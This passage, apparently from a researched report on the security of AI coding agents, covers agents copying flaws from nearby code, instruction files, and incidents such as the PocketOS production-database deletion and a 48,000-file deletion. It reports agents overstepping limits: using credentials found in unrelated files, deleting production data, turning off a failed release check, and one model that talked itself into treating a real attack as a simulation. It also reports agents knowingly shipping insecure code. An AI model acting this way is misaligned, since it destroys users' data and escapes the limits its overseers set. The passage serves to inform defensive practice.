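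The backend effects are small. Opus 5's loss of 2.1 points is about six of its 288 applications, which could easily be chance. All three agents did worse with insecure neighbours and better with secure ones, which is more persuasive evidence. When the researchers told agents to follow the existing style in a further test, five neighbours also had a larger effect than one. The C/C++ gap is much too large to dismiss as random variation between runs, though 20 tasks from five projects are a narrow basis for estimating its size elsewhere.

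The backend figure comparable to 35.4 is 7.8, since both measure the difference between secure and insecure surrounding code. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap between the two figures to how much the agent needs the existing code. It could write a backend application without opening the neighbouring code, but in a C/C++ project it had to read the surrounding code to learn which functions and data structures to use, and this often led it to the similar code.

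The design of the experiments probably contributed too. A backend application had to withstand exploits for all its applicable flaw types, so some would have failed regardless of the neighbouring code. A C/C++ task was tested only for the flaw whose safeguard the researchers had added to or removed from nearby code. They also chose tasks with a close match elsewhere in the repository, which makes copying more likely than in an average task.

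Agents seem to copy particular insecure patterns that fit the task, while their general standard of care stays about the same. In tests, neighbouring code whose flaw types could not occur in the new application had small and inconsistent effects, even when agents were told to follow the existing style. When the neighbouring code contained only one type of flaw, the new flaws were mostly of that type. The largest increases were in poorly protected credentials, access to files outside the intended folder, and cross-site scripting.

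### What instructions change

The researchers also added short instructions to the tasks to see whether they could weaken the effect or make it worse.

Many teams use their instruction file to tell agents to follow the repository's structure and code style. Adding this instruction made the problem worse. GLM 5.3's loss from insecure neighbours doubled from 4.5 to 9.0 points, while secure neighbours became more helpful for all three agents. In the C/C++ tasks, the gap widened for all five agents, to between 39 and 55 points. The instruction spreads good patterns as well as bad ones, so its effect depends on existing code that the person writing the instruction may never have checked.

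A second instruction was a warning: "Be careful when using existing code, and don't bring in bugs from it." In the C/C++ tasks, it improved every agent's results when the surrounding code was insecure and narrowed every gap. In the backend tasks, Opus 5 returned to the level it had reached without neighbours, GLM 5.3 recovered partly, and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than with no instruction. Agents also benefited less from secure neighbours than they did under the style instruction. Sun and colleagues conclude that the warning makes agents rely less on existing code of any quality, rather than teaching them to recognise the bad parts.

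The third was a general, one-sentence reminder to follow security best practice and avoid common vulnerabilities. It substantially improved backend applications even when there was no neighbouring code to copy. In the C/C++ tasks, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 91% to 100% when the surrounding code was secure and from 42% to 68% when it was insecure. Secure surrounding code alone helped this agent more (91%) than the reminder alone (68%).

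The C/C++ gaps remained between 11 and 32 points with either the warning or the reminder. The reminder narrowed the gap more for GLM 5.3 and both Claude models, while the warning narrowed it more for both GPT models, so neither is clearly the better default. A team loses little by including one, as long as nobody assumes that the agent will filter out bad examples as a result.

### Agents often recognise the flaw afterwards

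Ignorance does not explain most of these mistakes. For GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the researchers took C/C++ runs in which the agent had reproduced the flaw and continued each conversation in two separate branches. In one, they asked the agent to review its code and say whether it had any bugs. In the other, they asked why it had written the code that way.

The 69.9% recognition rate mentioned earlier is the average for these reviews, and rates ranged from 64.2% for Opus 5.5 to 75.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The researchers read the answers themselves and counted only those that named the specific flaw, not vague warnings or unrelated bugs. In 76.5% of the explanations, the agents said they had followed other code with a similar flaw.

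A model's explanation of its own behaviour may be a plausible story constructed afterwards, but here the experiment supports it, because changing the other code changed the result. The 69.9% needs more caution, because Sun and colleagues asked the review question only of agents whose code had the flaw. The figure therefore does not show how often the same agents would report problems in sound code. A reviewer that objects to everything would score well on this test but be little use to a team. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) adds to this doubt by reporting that agents, when asked to review their work on a series of programming requests, could barely tell correct work from incorrect work. Those reviews concerned whether the code did what was requested, so agents may still be better at spotting a missing bounds check.

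Other researchers have found the same mismatch between models' security knowledge and the code they write. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on secure code generation, calls it the "knowledge–actuation gap": models usually have knowledge of the relevant security concepts, but much of it is lost when they have to turn it into working code. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examined the agents' records from 434 runs that had produced a vulnerability. In 90 of these runs (20.7%), the agent had acknowledged the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a comment or recommendation in place of a fix. Agents therefore acknowledged risks during the work less often than models recognized them when asked directly, although the two studies used different tasks and measures.

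### How far the result generalises

The C/C++ experiment is small, and the code surrounding its tasks is partly artificial. For each task, the researchers rewrote the similar code until it consistently followed either the secure or the insecure pattern. A real repository often contains both, and an agent might find the secure example first. In the backend experiment, every insecure neighbour also had all its designated flaws at once. The measured gaps therefore reflect a contrast between extremes more than the difference between two typical companies' code.

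The C/C++ exploit test is also lenient, because it looks for one known flaw with one input. The only check that the code works is whether the project builds, so an agent could get credit for a function that does the wrong thing without crashing. These weaknesses make the absolute scores unreliable as measures of secure, working code. They matter less for the gap between the two versions of the repository, since both are tested the same way.

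The models may have seen the original projects in training. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the original source code in half of its runs but failed because it had no network access. GLM 5.3 mentioned remembering the code in 64% of its reasoning records. Having seen the code could have raised the models' scores, but the insecure surrounding code still had a large effect.

*A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these limits. Its 145 tasks are built from real vulnerabilities in 51 projects and seven programming languages. For 74 of the tasks, the repository already contained an insecure example with the same weakness, so the researchers did not have to write one. When they gave models the relevant safeguard and added one insecure example next to it, the share of code that worked but was open to attack rose by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points when they added irrelevant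 code of the same length.

An increase of 6.3 points is far below 35.4, which is unsurprising because Yu and colleagues added a single bad example and kept the good one, while the ETH experiment changed the similar code throughout. The smaller figure may be closer to what happens in a repository that mixes good and bad code, but the models tested received a fixed selection of code and did not explore the project as agents.

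When Yu and colleagues did let agents explore, only 9% of the agents' searches named a security concept. The agents came across the relevant safeguard in 27–36% of runs, but where an insecure example existed, they saw it in 43–51%. Safeguards often sit in a central module that looks nothing like the code the agent is writing, whereas related code that still has the flaw looks very similar. In OpenEMR, a medical records system, one task required a check on who may amend a patient's record. The correct permission appeared in a different part of the program, and the pages most like the new one had no check, so a search for similar code would tend to find an insecure example.

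### Repairing old code before delegating new work

Sun and colleagues advise developers to fix existing vulnerabilities before giving agents new tasks, and to add simple security reminders. In their experiment, agents did better when the surrounding code was secure. Where a project's similar code was mostly insecure to begin with, the secure version was in effect a repaired one, so the result offers some direct support for repair. The researchers did not follow a repaired project over months of ordinary development, so the long-term benefit is still a prediction.

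They also worry that flaws will accumulate. Once a team merges a copied flaw, the repository contains one more bad example for the next agent to find, and a single careless contribution can set the standard for much more capable agents. The ETH experiments covered only one step of this cycle. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* followed agents through chains of twenty requests drawn from real project histories. Agents that could complete most of the requests individually completed only about half of the chains, because they built later work on mistakes they had not noticed. Telling an agent that something was wrong recovered part of the loss. The study measured whether the code worked, not whether it was secure, so it makes a similar buildup of security flaws more plausible but does not demonstrate one.

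Few teams can repair every flaw before they next use an agent. The finding that unrelated flaws had little effect suggests starting with code that resembles the planned work, such as the existing download functions if the task is to add another. Yu and colleagues recommend checking an example for the required safeguards before using it as a template. Static analysis can help despite its false alarms, because a team can reject a suspicious example without proving that it is insecure.

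Developers also have to fix the other copies of a flaw. Yu and colleagues found a matching insecure example in 74 tasks, about half of their set, and all 74 come from projects whose developers were about to fix the flaw in one place. If the developers correct only the function named in the bug report, an agent can still copy the old mistake from the function next to it.

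## Harmful actions agents take while coding

A pull request shows the code an agent wrote but not the commands it ran while writing it. A reviewer can therefore find a flaw the agent copied from old code, but any harm the commands did can go unnoticed.

Suppose the agent building the invoice download cannot log in to the test database. It finds the password for the shop's live database in an old settings file and tests its changes there. The finished code could look the same as if the agent had stopped and asked for help, so a reviewer could approve every line without learning that the agent had altered real customer records. The harness may log the agent's commands, but the reviewer has to know there is a reason to check the log.

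An agent can also do harm before anyone reviews its code. Rejecting a pull request keeps bad code out of the product, but it doesn't restore a deleted database, and the team still has to replace an exposed password. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that replaces most permission prompts with an automated reviewer. The agent can edit files inside the project without a check, because the team can review those edits later. Most commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere go to the reviewer before they take effect.

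### Four causes of dangerous actions

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. The first is overeagerness, where the agent understands the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorised to achieve it. It might use a password it finds or delete something that seems to be in the way. The second is an honest mistake about how far an action's effects will reach, such as assuming a shared database is a test copy. The third is prompt injection, and the fourth is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own.

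Anthropic has published cases adapted from its internal log of agents' misbehaviour. The published cases describe what the agents did but not what permissions they had, so the last column of this table lists the control that seems, from each description, to have been missing.

| The user's task | What the agent did | Missing limit or check |
|---|---|---|
| Clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code) | Issued a command to delete branches on the shared server that matched a pattern | Confirmation of which branches to delete |
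| A task that required a login | Searched settings for other credentials after the login failed | Keeping unrelated credentials out of reach |
| Cancel "my job" on a computing cluster | Chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it | A check on who owned the job |
| Release a new version of some software | Repeated the release command with the safety check turned off after the check failed | A safety check that the agent cannot turn off |
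| Debug a script | Prepared to post the script on an outside website | A limit on where the agent can send code |

The log also includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster. The agent could read this personal credential, which it should not have been able to copy. Another agent tried to change the structure of a production database, and nothing kept it from trying this on the live system. Anthropic does not say how much lasting damage any of these actions caused.

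The first two causes are not always easy to distinguish. Anthropic attributes the branch deletion to overeagerness, but also says that the agent misinterpreted an instruction, which sounds more like an honest mistake. The guessed job could be either. The answer depends on what the agent understood at the time, which a list of commands seldom shows. The distinction has some practical value because a clearer rule might restrain an overeager agent, whereas an agent that is wrong about what a deletion will affect can break the rule while apparently trying to follow it.

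None of the published log cases involves prompt injection. An agent can encounter hostile text in almost anything it reads, so the possible harm depends heavily on its access at that moment. If it has no secrets to read and no way to send data outside, an attacker who redirects it can do much less. (The section on access covers these limits.)

Anthropic wrote that it did not see misaligned models in practice, although it tests each model for this. A later incident suggests this claim needs qualifying. A letter from US Rep. Casar's office quotes Anthropic's account of a test in which its Mythos 5 model "correctly identified" that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real. The model then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, but described it as reckless pursuit of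 an assigned task. This is neither a goal of the model's own nor an honest mistake, so the four causes don't cover every case neatly.

### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. An AI agent deleted its production database on April 24, 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

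The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes, when it hit a credential mismatch. Without asking, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. In a file unrelated to the task, it found and used an API token, which works like a password for programs. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it could also delete storage. The volume held the production database, and Railway's system deleted it without requiring confirmation. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

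The backups that PocketOS could see disappeared too, because Railway stored them in the same volume. The most recent copy PocketOS could restore on its own was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

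Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token gave full access. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the service did offer narrower tokens, including some limited to one project and one environment. The token in this case had the broadest access available. Abdelwahab admits that the token creation process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access. Crane may still be right that he could not have created a token just for managing web addresses, since Abdelwahab does not mention one. But a token limited to staging should have protected the production database.

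Railway also lacked a safeguard for deletions that programs requested directly. When a customer deleted a volume through the website, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing the data so the customer could change their mind, but it carried out programs' requests immediately. Railway has since added the same delay for those requests. With that delay, PocketOS would have had an outage it could reverse instead of losing a database.

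Accounts of the recovery are inconsistent, partly because Crane published his before it happened. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell him whether it could recover anything. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes a message from Crane, dated April 27, saying Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab says the customer has "all their data" back and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that a three-month gap remained, which may be left over from the earlier restoration. The statements from both companies suggest that the recovery was complete, though Crane doesn't say so explicitly in his message.

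When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether production used the same volume. This explanation fits the events. If it is accurate, the agent was overeager in using the token and deleting a volume nobody had asked it to delete, and it made an honest mistake about what the volume contained.

Written rules did not prevent any of this. The rule the agent quoted afterwards prohibited destructive commands in git, the program that manages a repository's history, unless the user requested them. Read literally, the rule would not cover deleting a storage volume, which is not a git command, though the agent wrote that it had broken the rule. Crane concludes that such rules are only advice to the model, and that the services an agent connects to must enforce the limits.

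In another case, described in Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, an agent ran a "destroy" operation in Terraform, a tool that creates and removes servers from a written description. The agent was trying to rebuild the setup properly, but the description also included a live website, DataTalks.Club. The operation deleted the site's database, which held two and a half years of records, and the snapshots its operator had relied on as backups. Amazon's support staff helped restore the data in about a day. The operator has since added the missing protection against deletion and plans to test regularly whether the database can be restored.

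### The 48,000 files on a Windows computer

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds from a live software project for analysing historical stock-options data. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had told the agent to copy the files it needed, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair tasks went well. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", the copy of the project used for testing.

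*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. The existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a new one to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 directory junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk, in this case to the working project. According to the developer's analysis, the script followed the junctions and deleted the project's files. Its log listed 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. The other 48,218 were the originals, which the agent had been told to leave alone.

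The deletion also damaged the project's local Git repository. InternetUA reports that the index survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore the files' contents. The developer admitted having no current copy in a remote repository. The agent told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something, but only after the script had finished.

If the account is right, this was an honest mistake in Anthropic's sense. The developer had asked for a new mirror, and deleting the old one was a reasonable way to start. The instruction to leave the originals alone was also clear, but it couldn't protect them once the agent had misjudged which files its script would reach. A sandbox that let commands write only to the mirror could have stopped the deletion. Antipov notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not work on Windows without WSL2, a Microsoft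 feature for running Linux inside Windows. A current copy on another server would have made the loss much smaller.

The evidence for this account is thin. Antipov found no independent confirmation of how many files were lost, and the developer's post is no longer online. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* uses "allegedly" in its headline. Later articles add little support, because many repeat earlier coverage of the same post. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, for example, cites TechRadar. The mechanism is plausible and the figures add up, but both come from the developer's own analysis. In another unconfirmed report, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user of OpenAI's Codex describes a similar loss of about 240 GB after moving personal folders to another drive. According to the post's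 title, the agent deleted files outside its project folder, which suggests that it too could write well beyond the project.

### Cyera's collection of cases

Individual stories can't show how often agents cause damage. Halamish and Tokarev (2026) looked more broadly in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study for the security company Cyera. They gathered 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, using incident databases, safety research, the security press and online forums. They used a series of Claude Opus 4.7 prompts to select and group the relevant cases, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases that they consider verified and relevant to businesses. In 188 of them, an AI system directly harmed an organisation without an outside attacker.

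*The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) belongs to a series in which Cyera promotes Agent Guardian, its product for supervising AI agents. This commercial interest doesn't make the cases false, but it is a reason for some scrutiny of how they were selected. The category counts add up to 218, which matches neither 344 nor 188, and Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference. Their examples include stalled robotaxis and a trading agent that lost money, so the total is not limited to coding agents. Some examples rest on a single user's complaint on GitHub. Halamish and Tokarev also say that PocketOS lost some data permanently, although Railway had reported a full recovery a month earlier, which raises doubts about how carefully they checked the "verified" cases.

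The collection contains only 27 cases from January to November 2025, but the number rises sharply from December. Halamish and Tokarev link the rise to the spread of coding agents in companies. As with Georgia Tech's count of CVEs, heavier use could account for much of the rise, and the cases don't show how often incidents occur for a given amount of use. Press attention probably also led more people to report incidents.

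The collection is more useful as a guide to the kinds of damage agents can do. Deletion and destruction of code is the largest group, with 65 cases, and Halamish and Tokarev attribute most of these to coding agents working without a confirmation step. Exposure of data and secrets accounts for only 22 cases, but this may be an undercount. People notice a missing database almost immediately, whereas a company may never discover a leaked password, or may replace it without telling anyone.

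## Onboarding an agent with instruction files

A new developer spends the first weeks on a team learning which tests matter and which folders to leave alone. An agent needs much of this written in its instruction file, which researchers also call a context file or memory file.

### How the file reaches the model

The harness finds the file and adds its text to the conversation ahead of the developer's request. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, describe how two harnesses do this. Claude Code puts the text in a message right after the system prompt, which holds the vendor's standing instructions, and adds a preamble telling the model to follow the text exactly. Codex uses the same kind of message without the emphatic preamble. In both cases the model will probably follow the text, but loading the file doesn't enforce it. Anthropic describes the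 contents of CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration".

Harnesses differ in where they look for instruction files. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven harnesses as of July 2026. Claude Code and Codex collect files from the folder where the developer starts the agent and from the folders above it, then join them into one text. OpenCode and Hermes check a list of possible file names and use the first one they find, so a forgotten old file can prevent the current one from loading. Files deeper in the project often load later. Mistral Vibe, for example, adds a subfolder's AGENTS.md only when the agent reads something in that subfolder. This saves space in the model's context, but the agent may plan a change before it sees the folder's rules.

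An instruction file's name can determine whether an agent reads it. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025) lists AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, GEMINI.md and two of GitHub's own formats among the files its agent reads. Claude Code ignored AGENTS.md as recently as June 2026. It now reads the file by default, but only if there is no CLAUDE.md in the working folder or above it. A developer's private CLAUDE.local.md also counts, so creating one for personal notes stops Claude Code from loading the team's AGENTS.md. The developer may not realise that colleagues' agents are working from different instructions.

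### When instructions conflict

Instructions can come from several levels at once. The table summarises those in Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*.

| Level | Applies to | When Claude Code loads it |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Everyone on a managed computer | At the start, before the other files |
| User | One developer, in all projects | At the start |
| Project | Everyone working in the repository | At the start |
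| Local | One developer, in one project | At the start, after the project file |
| Subfolder | Everyone working in the repository | When the agent opens a file there |

If a developer's own file says to run every test after each change but the project file says to run only the payments tests, Claude Code passes both instructions to the model, which, according to Anthropic, "may pick one arbitrarily". In June, Anthropic wrote that a project's rules loaded after a developer's personal ones and therefore took priority. By November, it had changed this to say that Claude may follow either.

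According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, files closer to the working folder override earlier ones because they appear later in the prompt. But Barbaste and colleagues point out that this precedence depends only on position. Codex doesn't delete the earlier instruction, so the model still receives both and has to resolve any conflict. Teams that want to replace the instructions entirely can use AGENTS.override.md, which Codex reads instead of the AGENTS.md in the same folder.

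Codex adds instruction files starting from the project's top folder and stops once their combined size reaches a limit, 32 KiB by default. If the general files are too long, Codex leaves out the specific guidance for the folder where the agent is working.

An organisation-wide file is therefore a weak way to set policy, even though developers cannot exclude it individually. Anthropic recommends it for guidance and refers administrators to the harness's settings for anything they need to enforce. (The section on access covers those settings and whether written prohibitions hold.)

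### A file for a payments service

This is what a short instruction file might look like for an imaginary payments service:

```markdown
# Payments service

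## Build
- `make setup` installs the dependencies.
- `make run` starts the service with invented customers.

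## Test
- Run `make test-unit` after every change.
- Run `make test-payments` before opening a pull request.
  It needs the database that `make run` starts.

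## Conventions
- Store amounts as whole cents, never as floating-point numbers.
- Raise `PaymentError` when a bank refuses a payment.
- Write messages with `logger`, not `print`.

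## Take special care
- `src/refunds/`: a retry must reuse the original request ID,
  or the customer may get two refunds.
- `migrations/`: add new files. Never edit old ones.
- `src/ledger/`: ask before changing anything.
```

Most of these lines cover something the agent could get wrong even after reading the code. For instance, it could find the test commands itself but might miss that one needs a running database. The line about refunds also includes a reason, which could help the agent apply the rule to a case its author did not foresee.

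Anthropic advises teams to add a line to the instruction file when Claude makes the same mistake twice, or when a reviewer catches something the agent should have known. It recommends instructions specific enough to check, such as "Use 2-space indentation" instead of "Format code properly", and fewer than 200 lines per file. Others put the limit at about 300 lines. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) notes that nobody had tested this kind of advice by varying one feature at a time, so the exact line limit matters less than the general advice to keep files short.

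### What real files contain

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,303 instruction files for Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot. They came from 1,925 public repositories where AI tools had already contributed code. The median length was 485 words for Claude Code files, 535 for Copilot and about 336 for Codex.

Two researchers labelled the topics in a random sample of 332 instruction files, and a third settled their disagreements. Testing appeared in 75.9% of the files, coding style and other implementation details in 70.8%, architecture in 68.1% and build commands in 63.0%. Only 14.8% (about 49 files) mentioned security. With a sample of this size, the true share could be roughly four points higher or lower.

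Even 14.8% probably overstates how many teams tell agents to write secure code, because the category also includes descriptions of a product's own security features. The example that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues print mostly explains which users can reach which services on a platform. An agent could use that information, but it isn't a rule about how to write new code. But some teams may keep secure-coding rules in an organisation-wide file or in the harness's settings, which a study of public repositories would miss.

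### Whether the files improve results

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test so far. Existing benchmarks mostly use well-known projects that had no instruction files when the tasks were created, so the researchers built a new one, CTXBENCH. It contains 138 tasks based on past pull requests from 12 Python projects whose developers had committed an instruction file. Many of the pull requests had vague descriptions and no tests, so an agent wrote a detailed description and a set of tests for each task. The researchers then reviewed the tests and edited 25 sets that were too strict.

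Four agents attempted every task in three situations: with no instruction file, with a file the agent's own model had written using the vendor's recommended command, and with the developers' file. In the table, the first figure is the percentage of tasks solved and the second is the average cost per task.

| Agent | No file | Model's file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2 / $1.15 | 65.2 / $1.33 | 70.3 / $1.30 |
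| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2 / $0.38 | 68.1 / $0.57 | 68.1 / $0.54 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3 / $0.18 | 50.7 / $0.20 | 55.8 / $0.19 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7 / $0.13 | 47.1 / $0.15 | 53.6 / $0.15 |

On average, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points and the models' files lowered it by about 2 points. Neither change was statistically significant, but the gap of about 4 points between the two kinds of file was (p = 0.038). Gloaguen and colleagues report this gap as 7%, relative to the lower success rate. They also tested models' files on SWE-bench Lite, an older set of 300 tasks from 11 popular projects, where the average success rate fell by only half a point.

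Instruction files had a much clearer effect on cost. Files written by models raised it by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBENCH, and files written by developers raised it by about 19%. Agents took more steps in every combination the researchers tested.

These results are for Python, a language that models handle well, and each agent tried each task only once. The task descriptions were also detailed, so an instruction file may have had less to add than it would to a typical two-sentence request. An earlier version of the paper was more negative, and *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* cites that version as showing that the files tend to reduce success. The current version supports the milder conclusion that the files cost money and, on average, make little difference to whether the code passes its tests.

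### Following instructions without better results

Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents did act on the instruction files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for installing Python libraries, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. With an instruction file present, agents also ran more tests and searched and read more files.

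Extra work of this kind helps only if it changes the final code. If an agent has already fixed a bug, rerunning the full test suite because the file requires it costs money without improving the fix. Removing the testing section from the models' files cut GPT-5.2's cost on CTXBENCH by about a fifth, while its success rate fell only slightly, from 68.1% to 66.7%.

Much of the content also repeats what agents can find on their own. Eight of the 12 developer-written files had an overview of the code, yet agents did not reach the relevant files meaningfully sooner with an instruction file than without one. GPT-5.1 mini took longer, partly because it searched for the instruction file and reread it, although the harness had already loaded it. When the researchers deleted all other documentation from the projects, the model-written files improved results by 2.7% on average and did better than the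 developer-written ones. A generated file may therefore be useful in a project with no documentation, but in most others it duplicates what is already there.

An instruction can also improve something that the benchmark doesn't measure. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that after two projects added a rule to indent code by four spaces, the share of AI-written lines breaking it fell from 60.8% to 11.0% in one and from 20.2% to 7.6% in the other. The rule is a plausible explanation, but two projects without a comparison group can't prove that it caused the change. A reviewer would notice the difference, though functional tests would usually pass either way.

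Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out model-written files for now and limiting developer-written files to requirements the README doesn't cover. Anthropic still offers a command that generates a starting file, but its newer checking tool proposes similar cuts, removing directory layouts and architecture overviews while keeping pitfalls, reasons and unusual conventions. Many teams would have a lot to cut, since 68.1% of the files in the larger study described the architecture.

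### When the file is out of date

A useless overview wastes a little money, but an outdated instruction can make the code worse. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects where the instruction file gave one convention, such as `print`, and the existing code consistently used another, such as logging. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to each project. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the existing code in 4.2%.

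Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs, but in those runs it still followed the file in 86.2% of its choices. Codex mentioned a conflict in only two of its 80 runs. In 20 runs it rewrote existing code to match the file, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed.

Xu and Wu attribute this to developers training models to prioritize instructions over text that a tool returns, which protects against prompt injection. The model receives the instruction file as an instruction but the code as output from a file-reading tool, so it follows the outdated line. This explanation fits the results, though following the file isn't always a mistake. A team that has just decided to replace `print` with logging might update the file first and expect new code to follow it. The agents' prompts contained only the feature request and didn't indicate which source was newer.

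As a remedy, Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user-level file saying that existing code takes precedence over documentation and that the agent should report any inconsistencies. Agents then followed the code in 91.4% of their choices, stopped rewriting it, and passed the tests in every run. However, the added sentence could also lead agents to copy more of a repository's old security flaws. Xu and Wu did not measure security, but in the ETH Zurich experiments, telling agents to follow the existing style made them copy more flaws from insecure code.

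It is harder to establish how often instruction files go out of date. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files had never changed after the first commit. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that developers had revised 59–67% of the files in their public repositories. The repositories differ, so both figures could be right. A file that is revised often may still be out of date. In a sample of 100 later edits, 66 added instructions and only 19 removed any, so old lines tend to stay.

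Instruction files can become outdated even in well-maintained projects. Supabase, which makes database software, moved its dashboard to version 19 of a web library, but one of its instruction files for agents still listed version 18 for 13 days. Anthropic now offers an audit command that checks for contradictions and references to missing files. It proposes edits and makes them only after the user agrees.

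### Who may change the file

The project file is in the repository, so anyone who can get a change merged can alter what every colleague's agent reads at the start of a session. A mistake in this file can affect every later task, not just one part of the program as a mistake in ordinary code would, so there is good reason to review a one-line edit to AGENTS.md at least as carefully as a one-line edit to the code.

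Agents make some of the edits to instruction files. One file in the *Agent READMEs* collection includes an instruction for AI agents to update it whenever they learn something that future tasks might need. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenHands instructs its model to save lasting facts in AGENTS.md, and that Gemini CLI lets the model edit its instruction file with the same tools it uses on code. This partly solves the problem of agents forgetting corrections, but it also lets a wrong conclusion from one session become an instruction in the next. Gemini CLI handles the reusable skills it extracts from past sessions more safely, by holding proposed changes in an inbox until the user approves them. Codex makes several configuration folders read-only for commands in its sandbox, but this protection doesn't cover an AGENTS.md in the project's top folder.

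Instructions can also come from strangers, for example when a developer opens a repository downloaded from the internet. Hermes scans each instruction file for signs of prompt injection and blocks the whole file if it finds any. Claude Code asks for approval the first time a project's file tries to import text from outside the working folder.

It is less clear how much bad guidance harms the code's security. Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026), in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, found only small effects, in no consistent direction. They ran each task once in each condition and could not distinguish the effects from chance, so the study neither demonstrates a danger nor rules one out. They also found that an agent's closing message did not reliably indicate whether its code was secure, even when the agent had recognised that the guidance was suspect. They advise developers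 to review these files as they would code, and to run security tests on what the agent produces.

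## Secure-coding requirements for generated code

Few of the instruction files in the *Agent READMEs* study mentioned security, so many teams that want secure-coding rules will have to add them. They can start from published guidance written for AI coding tools.

### What the published guidance requires

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) offers sample instructions that a team can copy into its instruction file. Employees of Microsoft, Google and Red Hat contributed to them. Balter and Wheeler, who worked on the guidance, write in *New OpenSSF Guidance on AI Code Assistant Instructions* (2025) that assistants will still make mistakes, but better prompts make a difference. The table summarises the main requirements.

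| Area | OpenSSF's sample instructions |
|---|---|
| Input validation | Check that user input has the expected format and length |
| Database queries | Use parameterised queries |
| Secrets | Keep passwords and keys out of the code, in environment variables or a secure vault |
| Authentication | Use standard libraries for passwords and tokens, and compare them in constant time so that response times reveal nothing |
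| Cryptography | Use established libraries and strong algorithms instead of writing new ones |
| Error handling | Log errors without revealing secrets or internal details to users |
| Dependencies | Choose well-known libraries, install them with the official package manager and specify their versions |

OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its Top 10 list of web-application risks, publishes a *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*. It leaves general secure coding to an older OWASP checklist and concentrates on problems more specific to agents, such as the invented and outdated libraries described earlier. It recommends that someone confirm each suggested library exists and be suspicious of any less than 30 days old. It also advises keeping secrets out of the project folder entirely, because an agent can read files there even when Git ignores them.

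Project CodeGuard is a set of security rules that Cisco released in October 2025 and donated to an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, in February 2026. As Santos (2026) explains in *Cisco's Donation of Project CodeGuard to CoSAI*, some rules, including the ban on passwords in code, are always in the agent's context, and the agent can load more specialised guidance when a task needs it. Cisco also suggests using the rules to plan a product and to review the finished code.

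OpenSSF advises most teams to use only the parts of its sample instructions that fit their project. Irrelevant instructions make the assistant more likely to write extra or incorrect code, because it tries to prevent attacks that can't happen.

OpenSSF also recommends against telling the assistant to "act as a software security expert", because in some experiments, models given an expert role often did poorly on these tasks or did worse than before. One plausible explanation is that the role doesn't specify which check to write or where to put it. OpenSSF may change this advice if new research points the other way.

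### One requirement, from rule to automated check

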